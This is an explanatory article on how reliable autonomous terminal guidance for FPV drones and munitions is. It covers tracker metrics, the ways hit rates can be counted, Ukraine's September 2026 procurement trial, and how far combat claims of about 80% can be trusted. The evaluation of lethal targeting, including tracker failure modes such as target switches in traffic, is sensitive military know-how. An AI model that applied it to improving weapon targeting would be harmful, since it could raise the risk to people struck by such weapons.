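# How reliable is autonomous terminal guidance outside controlled field trials?

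## What is autonomous terminal guidance, and what happens in a field trial?

Autonomous terminal guidance is software that steers a drone or missile over the last stretch of its flight by following the target in the weapon's own camera or other sensor, with no person at the controls. Terminal guidance itself is old. Many long-range air-to-air missiles fly most of their course on one guidance method, then switch to their own infrared or radar sensor as they close in. The technology has recently become smaller and cheaper, and companies in Ukraine now sell autonomous terminal guidance as an add-on for small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone. People in the Ukrainian drone business usually call the function last-mile navigation or last-mile targeting. One company's module, a camera and a small computer board with software, costs around $50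 to $100, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an interview study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study's evidence is mostly from 2024.

Ministries, developers and military units publish success figures for autonomous terminal guidance software. To interpret a figure, readers need to know how much of the work the software did and what kind of event the figure comes from.

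### The stages of an engagement

An attempt begins under manual control. With VGI-9, a Ukrainian system that drone manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used, the pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video for a target and confirms it by eye. The pilot then activates lock-on, which sets one object in view as the target for the software to follow. Software called a tracker then estimates where that object is in each new image, and the drone steers towards it.

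A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, works in much the same way. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another took over flying the drone.

After handing control to the software, a VGI-9 pilot can still make small changes to the drone's path during the final descent, as long as the radio link holds. A successful run may therefore include some human steering. Testers who want to measure the software alone have to forbid these changes or at least record them, which is why descriptions of trials often include a rule that the pilot takes both hands off the controller.

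An attempt can end in a hit on the chosen object, a miss, a hit on something else, or an abort. Even a hit on the chosen object needs a definition. Drone operators told CSIS that they expect a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably strike the tank or trench somewhere, though not necessarily where it would do the most damage. Aborts are harder to score. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, requires a system to end an engagement or get further input from its operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commanders intended. If every abort counts as a failure, a system scores worse for following this rule, but if aborts are left out, a system that aborts often will look more reliable than it is.

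### Who picks the target

People and software can divide the work in three ways. A person may pick the target and leave only the approach to the software. The software may propose a target and wait for a person to approve it. Or the software may select the target itself, within limits that people set before the flight.

Current reports mostly describe a person picking the target. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes this kind of guidance as fairly standard equipment on FPV drones. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link works, and the drone keeps heading for it after the link fails. The newspaper compared the technique to focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera and did not consider it much of a revolution.

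Autonomous terminal guidance has spread mostly because of jamming. An FPV pilot needs video and control signals until impact, but the link tends to fail at the end of the flight because Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach a few hundred metres. Hills and buildings can cut the signal too. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, long enough for a fast vehicle to move away before the pilot's correction arrives. If the pilot has already chosen the target when the link fails, the software only has to track it and steer, not find or identify it. This lets the drone continue without the link while keeping the processing demands on its small, cheap computer to a minimum.

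The same pattern holds for interceptors, the drones Ukraine uses against Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones. In *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*, Chomsky cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of a system in which the operator selects the target and orders the engagement, and software then guides the interceptor.

In some systems, software proposes a target and a person approves the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decides whether to attack. This limit comes from how people run the system, and the same drone could act more autonomously under other rules.

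Reports less often describe software that selects its own target, though such software is not new. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a small drone with a camera found several objects on a snow-covered test range in Sweden, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission and its limits and started the system, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

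The American directive classifies weapons mainly by who chooses the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and the definition expressly covers terminal guidance onto such targets. This applies whether the operator picks the target or approves it. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention after activation is autonomous, even if an operator watches and can stop it. Such supervision differs from approval because the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects, rather than waiting for the operator to agree.

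The US Department of Defense counts some homing munitions as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target by themselves after launch. To qualify, they must rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the operator's selected targets are within the sensor's reach when it switches on. Whether the munition attacks the target the operator chose therefore depends on what else is nearby. The sensor can be assumed to see only the intended vehicle on an empty road, but that assumption needs evidence in traffic.

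Just Security describes a related problem with groups of targets. A brigade launches drones at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear under the directive's present wording whether searching for single tanks nearby still carries out the operator's choice. That wording may change, since by July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

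Even for a single trial, news reports can leave it unclear what the person did and what the software did. Brave1, the Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, ran a trial with the defence ministry in September 2026. It said the drone had to "independently acquire" a moving target (LB.ua, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's headline, *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* ("The drone itself finds and destroys the target"), goes further. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* states that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". These accounts are compatible, because a person can order the attack and leave the software to find the vehicle, or mark the vehicle on the screen and leave the software to track it. The two arrangements could produce the same score on a range with only one vehicle, but probably not on a busy street.

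A success rate needs to be reported with whether a person or the software chose the target. When a person chooses, a bad choice counts as that person's error, so the rate measures only how well the system keeps track of the target and steers toward it. The rate for a system that chooses its own targets also includes mistakes in finding and identifying them. A high success rate with human-chosen targets is therefore weak evidence about how well a system performs when it chooses for itself.

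### Detection, recognition and tracking

Engineers divide analysis of the image into three tasks. Detection is noticing something of interest in the image. Recognition, which CSIS calls classification, is working out what it most likely is, such as a vehicle, a person or a building. Tracking is following it from one image to the next.

Detection, recognition and tracking can fail separately. For example, someone might film the street from an upstairs window and try to keep a fingertip on one white delivery van on the phone's screen. If the person doesn't notice the van because it is parked in deep shade, detection has failed. If the person sees the van but takes it for an ambulance, recognition has failed. If the person identifies the van correctly but loses it as it turns the corner, tracking has failed.

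The street also contains most of what makes tracking hard. Pale awnings, road markings and parked white cars are clutter, background detail that resembles the target or hides its outline. A bus pulls up and covers the van for a few seconds, which is called occlusion. Meanwhile, a second van from the same firm comes the other way. It is a lookalike, similar enough to follow by mistake (research papers call it a distractor). When the bus moves off, the person may find the right van again, which is called re-acquisition. Or they may follow the second van without noticing the mistake, because there is still a white van under their fingertip.

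That last error is a target switch, in which the tracker moves from the chosen object to another without reporting a loss. It is especially hard to score because the box on the screen stays steady, so the recording looks like a success to a viewer who does not know which van was chosen. A trial with only one vehicle cannot produce a switch to a second vehicle, even if the software is prone to it.

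Success at one task is a poor predictor of success at the others. A tracker can follow a patch of pixels without recognising what it shows. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that such trackers struggle when the target passes through shadows or along a treeline, and that his own software copes better because it recognises the target. He sells the software, so his claim needs testing. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the same newspaper that recognition also has limits. Ukrainian developers have a great deal of video, but most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said the resulting software can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. A trial in which the software correctly picks out "a vehicle" doesn't test whether it can make these harder distinctions.

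### From demonstration to combat

In most field trials, the organiser marks out a range and chooses a target vehicle, which may be stationary or moving. The rules set how far the drone must fly and often the distance from which it must lock on. A minimum lock-on distance matters when the software is meant to counter jamming, because if the drone locked on just before impact, the pilot would still have to fly it most of the way over a link that could be jammed. Each team gets a set number of attempts and passes if it scores enough hits. In the Ukrainian trial of September 2026, for instance, a team had up to three attempts and passed if it hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle at least twice.

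All these settings affect the difficulty. A longer approach gives the tracker more time to lose the target, and a more distant target covers fewer pixels when the software locks on. The target's surroundings matter as much, but organisers publish less about them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gave the distances, drone size, vehicle type and pass rule, but did not describe what else stood or moved near the vehicle.

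How much a result shows depends on the purpose of the event. A demonstration is meant to show that something can be done. The Swedish flight was a demonstration. TechRadar describes one successful strike but doesn't give the number of attempts, and the drone maker's own account of its winter event doesn't mention the strike. Accounts of demonstrations also tend to use adjectives where a test report would give counts. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that, after a 2026 demonstration of a Dutch company's guidance software on a Ukrainian interceptor, Brave1 announced "high efficiency" in detecting, tracking and intercepting aerial targets. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was a different matter.

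The newspaper attended a demonstration on a training field in western Ukraine. A reconnaissance drone photographed a parked civilian car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car by matching them with its own camera view. Light rain blurred the lens and sent the drone off course for about twenty minutes. It eventually recovered without help from the operators and swooped over the car a few times. The demonstration succeeded, but one flight cannot show how often the drone would recover in rain and how often it would fly away.

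In an engineering test, which American officials call a developmental test, engineers check the system against its design requirements and deliberately change conditions to find out where it fails. Controlled conditions help them identify causes. If only the rain changed between two sets of flights, the rain is the likely cause of any difference in the results. In an operational test, typical users operate the system in conditions meant to resemble combat. The US Department of Defense requires both kinds of test and assigns their oversight to different officials. It requires weapons to work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which includes an enemy who takes countermeasures. The Ukrainian trial was closer to an engineering test, since company teams flew one prescribed scenario, although its purpose was to decide what the armed forces should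 buy.

The American directive distinguishes combat use from testing by defining fielding as placing a weapon into operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. In Ukraine the two overlap. According to the ministry, the interceptor system that Chomsky describes had passed its tests under combat conditions in the Kharkiv region. Combat has the real enemy, weather and clutter that a test range lacks, but nobody holds these conditions constant or assigns which missions use the guidance function. RBC-Ukraine notes that soldiers will decide that mission by mission. If they save the function for targets that suit it, the combat success rate will be high for that reason alone, but if they use it only when jamming has made every other option hopeless, the rate will understate what the software can do.

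## Which measures show whether guidance worked?

A "success rate" for target-following software can describe video frames or whole flights. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin et al., 2026) uses the term for the share of frames in which the tracker locates the target accurately enough. *DeTrack* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) uses it for the share of simulated flights that end with the drone within a set horizontal distance of its target. A military unit that announces a success rate probably means hits divided by attempts, which is more clearly called a "hit rate".

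Frame-level measures come from computer vision research and test the tracker alone. Outcome-level measures such as the hit rate test the whole system, including the aircraft and often the pilot.

### Scoring a tracker frame by frame

To score a tracker, researchers usually take a recorded video and draw a box around the target in each frame. They then run the tracker on the video and compare its boxes with their own. The basic comparison is overlap, also known as intersection over union:

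$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of the boxes}}$$

Overlap ranges from 0 for boxes that don't touch to 1 for boxes that match exactly. Shifting one of two matching boxes sideways by a third of its width lowers the overlap to 0.5.

The success rate is the share of frames in which the overlap exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{frames with overlap above the threshold}}{\text{all frames}}$$

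Many researchers set the overlap threshold at 0.5. In *Visual object tracking performance measures revisited*, Čehovin, Leonardis and Kristan (2015) thought this too strict for general use, because boxes that look well matched may only just reach it. They also ran 16 trackers on 25 videos and found that changing the threshold could change which tracker came out ahead. Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by plotting the success rate at every threshold and reporting the area under the curve, which Čehovin and colleagues proved is equal to the average overlap.

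Precision is based on distance. Researchers measure how far the centre of the tracker's box lies from the centre of the true one, and report the share of frames in which this error stays within a set limit:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{frames with centre error within the limit}}{\text{all frames}}$$

Borne and colleagues adjust the error for the target's size, because an error of ten pixels matters little when a truck fills the screen and a great deal when the truck is a speck. *MONCE Tracking Metrics* (Rapko, Xie and Walsh, 2022), a paper from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, uses "precision" in another sense, where a tracker gets a low score if it keeps reporting targets that are not there.

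Success rate and precision stay the same if someone shuffles the frames. For a weapon the order matters, because a tracker that loses the target may get no second chance. Borne and colleagues, whose work the French defence ministry's innovation agency funded, therefore propose a normalised time to first failure:

$$\text{normalised time to first failure} = \frac{T}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of frames in the video and *T* is the number of frames before the overlap first drops to zero. A tracker that never loses the target scores 1.

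The result is a share of the video, so a score of 0.5 means five seconds in a ten-second clip and thirty seconds in a one-minute clip. Rapko and colleagues account for duration with a measure called longevity, the percentage of targets that a tracker follows without any error up to a given number of frames. If an approach lasts 200 frames, a tester can look up the percentage at 200 frames.

Time to first failure also throws away everything after the failure. Čehovin and colleagues describe a tracker that failed at a brief partial occlusion near frame 175 of one video, although it could follow the target reliably through the rest once they restarted it. Mean time between failures uses the whole recording:

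$$\text{mean time between failures} = \frac{\text{total time on target}}{\text{number of failures}}$$

A tracker that correctly tracks its target for a total of 3,000 frames and loses it six times has a mean time between failures of 500 frames, or about 17 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Carr and Collins argue for this measure in *Assessing Tracking Performance in Complex Scenarios Using Mean Time Between Failures*, partly because a dummy algorithm that did no tracking scored well on most of the alternatives. They count mistaking one object for another as a failure, as well as losing an object.

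The mean has its own weaknesses. It doesn't show whether the failures were concentrated in one place, and all six might have happened at the same underpass. If the tracker can't find the target again by itself, someone also has to restart it before the count can continue. *A Novel Performance Evaluation Methodology for Single-Target Trackers* (2015) warns that restarts may bias the scores. Restarts are a reasonable model of a surveillance operator who occasionally corrects the software, but nobody can restart the tracker on a drone whose link has failed, so time to first failure is the more relevant measure for that drone.

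### Two trackers with the same success rate

Suppose two trackers run on the same 100-frame video, and in every frame each tracker's box either fits the target well or misses it completely. Tracker A holds the target for frames 1 to 70 and then loses it for good. Tracker B holds it for frames 1 to 20, loses it for 30 frames, then holds it again for frames 51 to 100.

| Measure | Tracker A | Tracker B |
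|---|---|---|
| Frames on target | 70 | 70 |
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Mean time between failures | 70 frames | 70 frames |
| Normalised time to first failure | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Average overlap and the share of correct frames can stay high when a tracker loses its target early, as long as it finds the target again. Of the three measures compared here, only the time to first failure shows the early loss. In an experiment by Čehovin and colleagues, one tracker lost its target during an occlusion early in a video and found it again later. It ranked higher on average overlap and share of correct frames than on time to first failure.

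Tracker A looks better on time to first failure, but that measure doesn't show whether the drone would have hit its target. If the 100 frames were the last 100 of an attack on a truck, Tracker A would have no target for the final 30, which is one second at 30 frames per second. The drone may still hit a parked truck if it holds its course, but it will probably miss one that is turning off the road.

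Tracker B has no target in the middle of the approach. If the drone flies straight on and the truck is still in view at frame 51, the software has 50 frames to correct the course, and a hit is quite likely. But if the box settles on a second truck at frame 21, the drone will start turning towards it. The first truck may then be out of view by frame 51, and if so, the tracker will not recover it.

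So a drone using either tracker could hit or miss. The time to first failure measures how long the tracker runs before it first loses the target, but the outcome also depends on how the target moves and what the aircraft does without a track. None of the formulas include either factor. Even with a perfect tracking score, a drone can miss if it can't turn sharply enough to follow a fast vehicle.

Frame scores also don't show what the tracker followed instead. The overlap with the chosen truck is zero whether the box has drifted onto empty road or onto a bus. Rapko and colleagues use measures that cover several objects at once, and they check separately whether each object keeps its original label. In one of their 100-frame examples, two of eight objects swapped labels for a single frame. The summary overlap score was still 0.990, but their longevity count, the number of objects tracked without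 error, fell from eight to six.

### Recorded video and flight

In flight, the tracker's output affects what the camera captures next, because the aircraft steers towards the point where the software estimates the target to be. If the tracking box slides onto a tree, the drone turns towards the tree. The real target then moves out of the picture, and the tracker can no longer find it by searching the image.

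A recorded video shows the same images whatever the tracker does. The person or system that filmed it usually kept the target in view, even after the point where the tracker loses it. Borne and colleagues point out that if the lost tracker's search area wanders around the image, it may find the target again by chance, which inflates its score. Tracker B could have recovered the target this way in its last 50 frames.

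In *Towards 360° Embodied UAV Tracking Without Turning*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the same software in two ways, using simulated drones that follow people, vehicles and other drones at a distance. The work does not involve weapons. In the replay test, the software received the views recorded during an expert's flight and issued steering commands, but the commands did not affect the next picture. The researchers added up the commands to work out where the drone would have gone. In the other test, the software steered the simulated drone itself. One model succeeded in 131 of 150 episodes (87.33%) on replay and in 8 of 150 (5.33%) when it steered.

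Part of that gap comes from the scoring. On replay, the drone only had to stay within a permitted range of distances from the target. When it steered itself, it also had to keep the target visible, and the simulation included the software's computing delay. The episodes lasted 40 to 200 seconds, so the 5.33% doesn't show how a short final approach would go.

A second comparison by Li and colleagues, between the original model and an improved version, avoids the problem of unequal rules. The improved version scored slightly lower on replay (84% against 87.33%) but succeeded in twice as many episodes when it steered (16 against 8). These numbers are small, but a buyer who had seen only the replay scores would have picked the model that steered less successfully.

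Tests on recorded video can also overstate a tracker's performance, because the software usually gets as long as it needs to process every frame. Borne and colleagues tested one tracker, OSTrack, this way and then on a small computer of the kind a drone might carry, where it processed only about ten frames per second. Its success rate on the same videos fell from 75.9% to 58.6%.

Researchers have several ways to score how well a tracker steers an aircraft. *Sim4CV* (2017), a paper on a simulator for computer vision, proposes flying the same course twice, once with the tracker in control and once with the target's true position fed to the controls. The difference between the two paths is the error the tracker adds. This is hard to measure outdoors, where satellite positioning can be off by five to ten metres.

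*UAV-Track VLA* (2026) counts the frames a drone spends on target but sets all frames to zero after a "fatal failure", which occurs when the drone is out of range or the target is out of view for longer than a set tolerance. Li and colleagues end an episode after 15 bad frames in a row. Under that rule, tracker B's run would stop during its 30-frame gap with 20 frames on target instead of 70, while tracker A would keep its 70.

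None of these scores applies to weapons without changes. *AeroAct* (2026), on drones that fly by spoken or written instructions, reports final distance and collisions separately, and counts any collision against the drone. But an attack drone is meant to collide with its chosen target, so a tester needs to record what the drone struck as well as how close it came to the target.

### Hits per launch, per lock-on or per approach

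The hit rate is the share of attempts that hit the chosen target. The wrong-target rate is the share that end on some other object, and the abort rate is the share that the system or its operator breaks off. All three rates depend on what counts as an attempt.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit launches 100 drones. Twenty never reach lock-on because they crash, lose their link too early or find nothing to attack. The other 80 lock on to a target. The software or the pilot aborts 16 of these attacks, which leaves 64 completed approaches. Of those, 48 hit the chosen target, 10 hit nothing of importance and 6 hit a different object.

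| Outcome | Count | Per launch (100) | Per lock-on (80) | Per completed approach (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit on chosen target | 48 | 48% | 60% | 75% |
| Miss | 10 | 10% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Hit on wrong target | 6 | 6% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| Abort | 16 | 16% | 20% | not counted |

The unit could accurately report a hit rate of 48% and the manufacturer 75% for the same flights, because hits can be counted per launch, per lock-on or per completed approach. A commander deciding how many drones to send needs the rate per launch. The rate per lock-on is a fairer measure of the guidance software because it excludes drones that crashed on the way. The rate per completed approach is the most flattering and the least useful, because it also excludes every flight in which the software lost the target and aborted the approach.

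Comparisons between guided and manually flown drones are especially easy to get wrong. If the guided drones' rate is calculated per lock-on and the manual pilots' rate per launch, the guided drones gain an advantage that has nothing to do with their software. With the invented counts above, that advantage would be 12 percentage points.

Even "per lock-on" can be counted in two ways, because a pilot may lock on, lose the target and lock on again during one flight. If the 80 drones that locked on needed 100 lock-ons, the hit rate is 60% per drone but 48% per lock-on. Similarly, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, scorers usually count the same vehicle as a new target in every image in which it appears, which produces large totals from very few vehicles.

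The same chapter describes how scorers may excuse a system for missing certain targets, such as those that are out of range, mostly obscured or under camouflage netting. This can be reasonable, since a buyer may want to know whether the product meets its specification, which may not cover hidden vehicles. But leaving out these attempts can raise the hit rate without any improvement in the guidance. Suppose that trees mostly hid the target in 20 of the 80 lock-ons, and that only 3 of those 20 attempts hit. If the testers excuse all 20, the hit rate per lock-on rises from 60% (48 of 80) to 75% (45 of 60).

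### Misses, aborts and wrong hits

Subtracting the hit rate from 100% gives a failure rate that combines events with very different consequences. In the invented example, that rate is 32 failures in 80 lock-ons. A miss wastes the drone and may do damage wherever it comes down. After an abort, the target is still there, but the operator may be able to try again. A hit on the wrong target may kill people whom nobody decided to attack.

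Adding misses, wrong hits and aborts together can also make a safer system look worse. Suppose the developer changes the software so that it aborts more readily when it is unsure of the target, and the unit repeats the 80 lock-ons. The result is 44 hits, 8 misses, 1 wrong hit and 27 aborts. Total failures have risen from 32 to 36, and the hit rate per lock-on has fallen from 60% to 55%, but wrong hits have fallen from 6 to 1. Many commanders, and any civilians nearby, would prefer the second version. The hit rate per completed approach has risen to 83%, so whether the change looks like an improvement depends on which hit rate is used.

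Čehovin and colleagues object to combined scores in tracking research for a related reason. They analysed a measure that merges accuracy and failures into one number, and showed that quite different trackers can get the same score. A reader who sees only that score can't tell whether a tracker drew its boxes badly or often lost the target.

Someone choosing between two products may still want a single figure. They can get one by weighting each outcome, but then they have to decide how many misses are as bad as one wrong hit. That is a moral and legal judgement that can't be settled by a trial. If the separate counts are public, other people can apply their own weights.

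An abort is correct if the target has disappeared behind a building but an error if the target is in plain view, so testers need to know what was in front of the camera. They also need to check for the opposite mistake, in which the software carries on after the target has gone. Rapko and colleagues measure how often a tracker correctly reports that an object is absent. One tracker in their examples took about 175 frames to recognise reliably that an object had left the picture. A weapon that relied on it could fly on for several seconds towards something that was no longer there, and its low abort rate would look like a good result.

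## What have recent trials and combat reports shown?

### The Ukrainian trial of September 2026

The clearest recent result comes from the trial that Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 announced in September 2026. Each of the seven companies taking part had to fit its guidance module to a multirotor drone larger than 10 inches (Ukrainians usually size drones by their propellers) that could carry at least 2 kg. The drone had to fly 2 km, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. A team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six companies passed, and the organisers recommended their products for procurement.

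The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine called this the first large-scale test of the technology with a single scenario and clear criteria. Those rules make the result more useful than most, because no company could choose an easier distance than its rivals and the hands-off rule kept pilots from helping during the approach. The 500-metre minimum also meant the software had to guide the drone for a substantial time, about 18 seconds for a drone flying at 100 km/h, for example.

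But the ministry published the number of teams that passed, not the number of hits. The six successful teams must have scored at least 12 hits between them, and the seventh at most one. If every team used all three attempts, the overall hit rate could be anywhere from 57% (12 hits in 21 attempts) to 90% (19 in 21). With so few attempts per team, some may also have passed or failed by luck.

The ministry also did not report the light, the weather, or the vehicle's speed and route. It did not say whether other vehicles were nearby, whether anything hid the target from the camera, or whether anyone jammed the drones. It did not describe the failed attempts either, so readers cannot tell whether a drone missed because of a motor fault or because its tracker locked onto a bush. The test may have been harder than the announcement suggests, since the driver may, for instance, have swerved between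 trees. But without these details, the result cannot be used as evidence of how well the guidance handles trees or traffic.

It is also unclear how the organisers chose the seven companies. The ministry says more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets*. If the best-prepared companies volunteered, a pass rate of six in seven is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

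The ministry added that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the beginning of the year. This is a count rather than a success rate, so if units launched ten times as many guided drones, it would rise tenfold even if the software had not improved.

### How 80% became the usual figure

Several combat claims for guided FPV drones put the hit rate at or near 80%, a figure that appeared as a forecast in July 2024. In Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024), Brave1's AI lead, Max Makarchuk, estimated that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time and that new pilots might manage only 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80%. Makarchuk was well placed to know what developers expected, but his employer exists to promote Ukrainian defence technology.

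In October, DefenseMirror's *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024) reported the forecast improvement as already achieved, with Ukrainian drones going from 50% to 80%. About three weeks later, Reuters still presented 80% as a prediction in a story that The Christian Science Monitor ran as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. The newspaper's introduction mentions "early tests" in which automated pilots were far more likely to hit, but the story itself contains no test results.

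In a CSIS study published in March 2025, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. She based this on interviews and reported that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures, but she did not publish counts of launches and hits. Such agreement is some evidence, especially when it includes soldiers who use the drones. However, some interviewees worked for companies that sell the technology, and people in a small industry may have heard the same number from each other.

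CSIS summarises the improvement as "three to four times", but this depends on who was flying the unguided drones. Operators told Bondar that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. The guided drones' rate of 70 to 80 percent is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots. Guided drones were also scarce. According to Breaking Defense's report on the study, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, though Bondar cautioned that the true number might be much higher. If units gave their few guided drones to their best pilots, some of the software's apparent benefit came from the pilots' skill.

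Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, made a similar claim to the Kyiv Independent, saying that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his products. The newspaper called these results preliminary and did not say how many flights they covered. It also quoted Bondar, who suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

### Two developers' combat records

More detailed figures exist for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a report in the French newspaper Le Monde about a frontline unit that bought a first batch after a demonstration. According to that report, the unit's first ten launches all hit their targets, including some in "radio shadow", where terrain blocks the pilot's signal. The unit then ordered 30 more modules.

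Another unit, the 412th Nemesis brigade, bought 100 TFL-1 modules, and one of its pilots said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Velhan presents the ten hits in ten launches as test data and the Nemesis result as combat experience. The difference might be an early indication of how much performance falls in combat, but it might also come from different pilots, targets or drones, and both samples are small.

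The American company Shield AI makes a claim about a wider range of weapons. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, its president, Ryan Tseng, says that munitions assisted by the company's Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75% of the time "in real conflicts". Comparing this figure with others would require knowing whether it is a percentage of launches, lock-ons or completed approaches. "Assisted" is also a broad term. CSIS describes Hivemind as software that works out an aircraft's position when satellite navigation is unavailable, so a munition could hit its target because the software helped it reach the right place, with little help in following the target.

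### How much of the gain comes from jamming

Even if a rise from 20% to 80% is accurate, it may not show that the software follows targets well. Many manually flown drones fail because the pilot loses the link, after which, Reuters reported, the drone either falls to the ground or continues in a straight line. Software that can finish the attack by itself prevents many of these failures, even if it follows a target no better than a pilot with a clear picture would.

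A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Defence24 mentions a briefing to the UK Parliament that noted reports attributing 75% of Ukrainian drone losses to Russian electronic warfare. Losing a drone is not quite the same as missing a target, but suppose the share is similar. If pilots fly 100 drones by hand and 20 hit, jamming causes 60 of the 80 failures. The link holds in the other 40 flights, and the pilots hit in half of them. If the same unit added guidance software that took over when the link failed and also hit half the time, it would gain 30 hits, for a total of 50.

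| | Launches | Hits by hand | Hits with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link holds | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Link jammed | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| **All launches** | **100** | **20** | **50** |

The hit rate rises from 20% to 50% even though the software is no more accurate than the pilots. The further rise to 80% could have similar explanations. CSIS also attributes low manual hit rates to signal delays, hills that block the radio and the difficulty of flying an FPV drone. Guidance software helps with all of these problems, and none of them involves telling one vehicle from another.

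So a tracker can bring a large gain in combat even if it would often switch to the wrong vehicle in traffic. The gain is real and valuable to a unit whose drones keep crashing, but it doesn't measure how reliably the same drone would stay on its target on a busy road, which a commander would want to know before using it there.

A better comparison would use fibre-optic drones, which are immune to radio jamming because a thin cable carries their video and commands. If pilots flew these against the same kinds of targets as the guided drones, the effect of jamming would largely disappear, and the remaining difference would better reflect tracking and steering. Russia and Ukraine both have plenty of fibre-optic drones and, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), turned to expanding their use after running into problems with machine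 vision. But CSIS's baseline is the ordinary FPV mission, and Azhnyuk's appears to be the same.

### Strikes that nobody saw

Jamming also makes results harder to check, because an operator who loses the video may not know what the drone hit. Dmytro Vovchuk, chief operating officer of the Ukrainian software company NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters in 2024 that strikes could not always be visually confirmed because of heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets. His company had by then sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software and delivered over 10,000. He said three tanks were "definitely destroyed", along with many logistics targets. A developer may therefore know little about what happened to its products. The small number of tanks doesn't mean that the other drones missed, since units may not have used all of them and probably aimed many at other targets.

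How a unit counts unconfirmed strikes can greatly change its hit rate. Suppose a unit makes 100 guided attacks and sees 40 hits and 10 misses, but can't tell what happened in the other 50. Its hit rate is 40% if it counts the unconfirmed attacks as misses, 80% (40 of 50) if it leaves them out, and 90% if it counts them as hits.

Leaving out the unseen attacks works only if they went about as well as the others, and they probably didn't. Video tends to cut out under heavy jamming, which is also when the software has to work alone. In the flights that the unit can see to the end, the pilot may still have been able to correct the course. A reconnaissance drone overhead can film the impact, unless jamming cuts off its video too.

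### Choosing when to use guidance

Ukrainian units used guided drones on selected missions rather than a random sample. In late 2024 the deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, said forces were using AI systems in a targeted way in special operations. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, who commands a brigade that has used the TFL-1 since March 2025, said its capabilities show most clearly in "special missions". His endorsement appears in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, alongside the company's own description of its product.

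Special missions may have experienced pilots, good reconnaissance and a large, valuable target, but they may also be unusually difficult. Vovchuk said his company's software had allowed strikes on targets that were protected by electronic warfare and previously not worth the cost of attacking. A unit could work out whether this selection raises or lowers the hit rate only if it also recorded the missions in which it decided not to use guidance.

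### Reports of weaker performance

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision drones for almost two years. He called the technology "raw" and said its performance was mediocre on the tactical drones used at the front. He said it had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. In his view, guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

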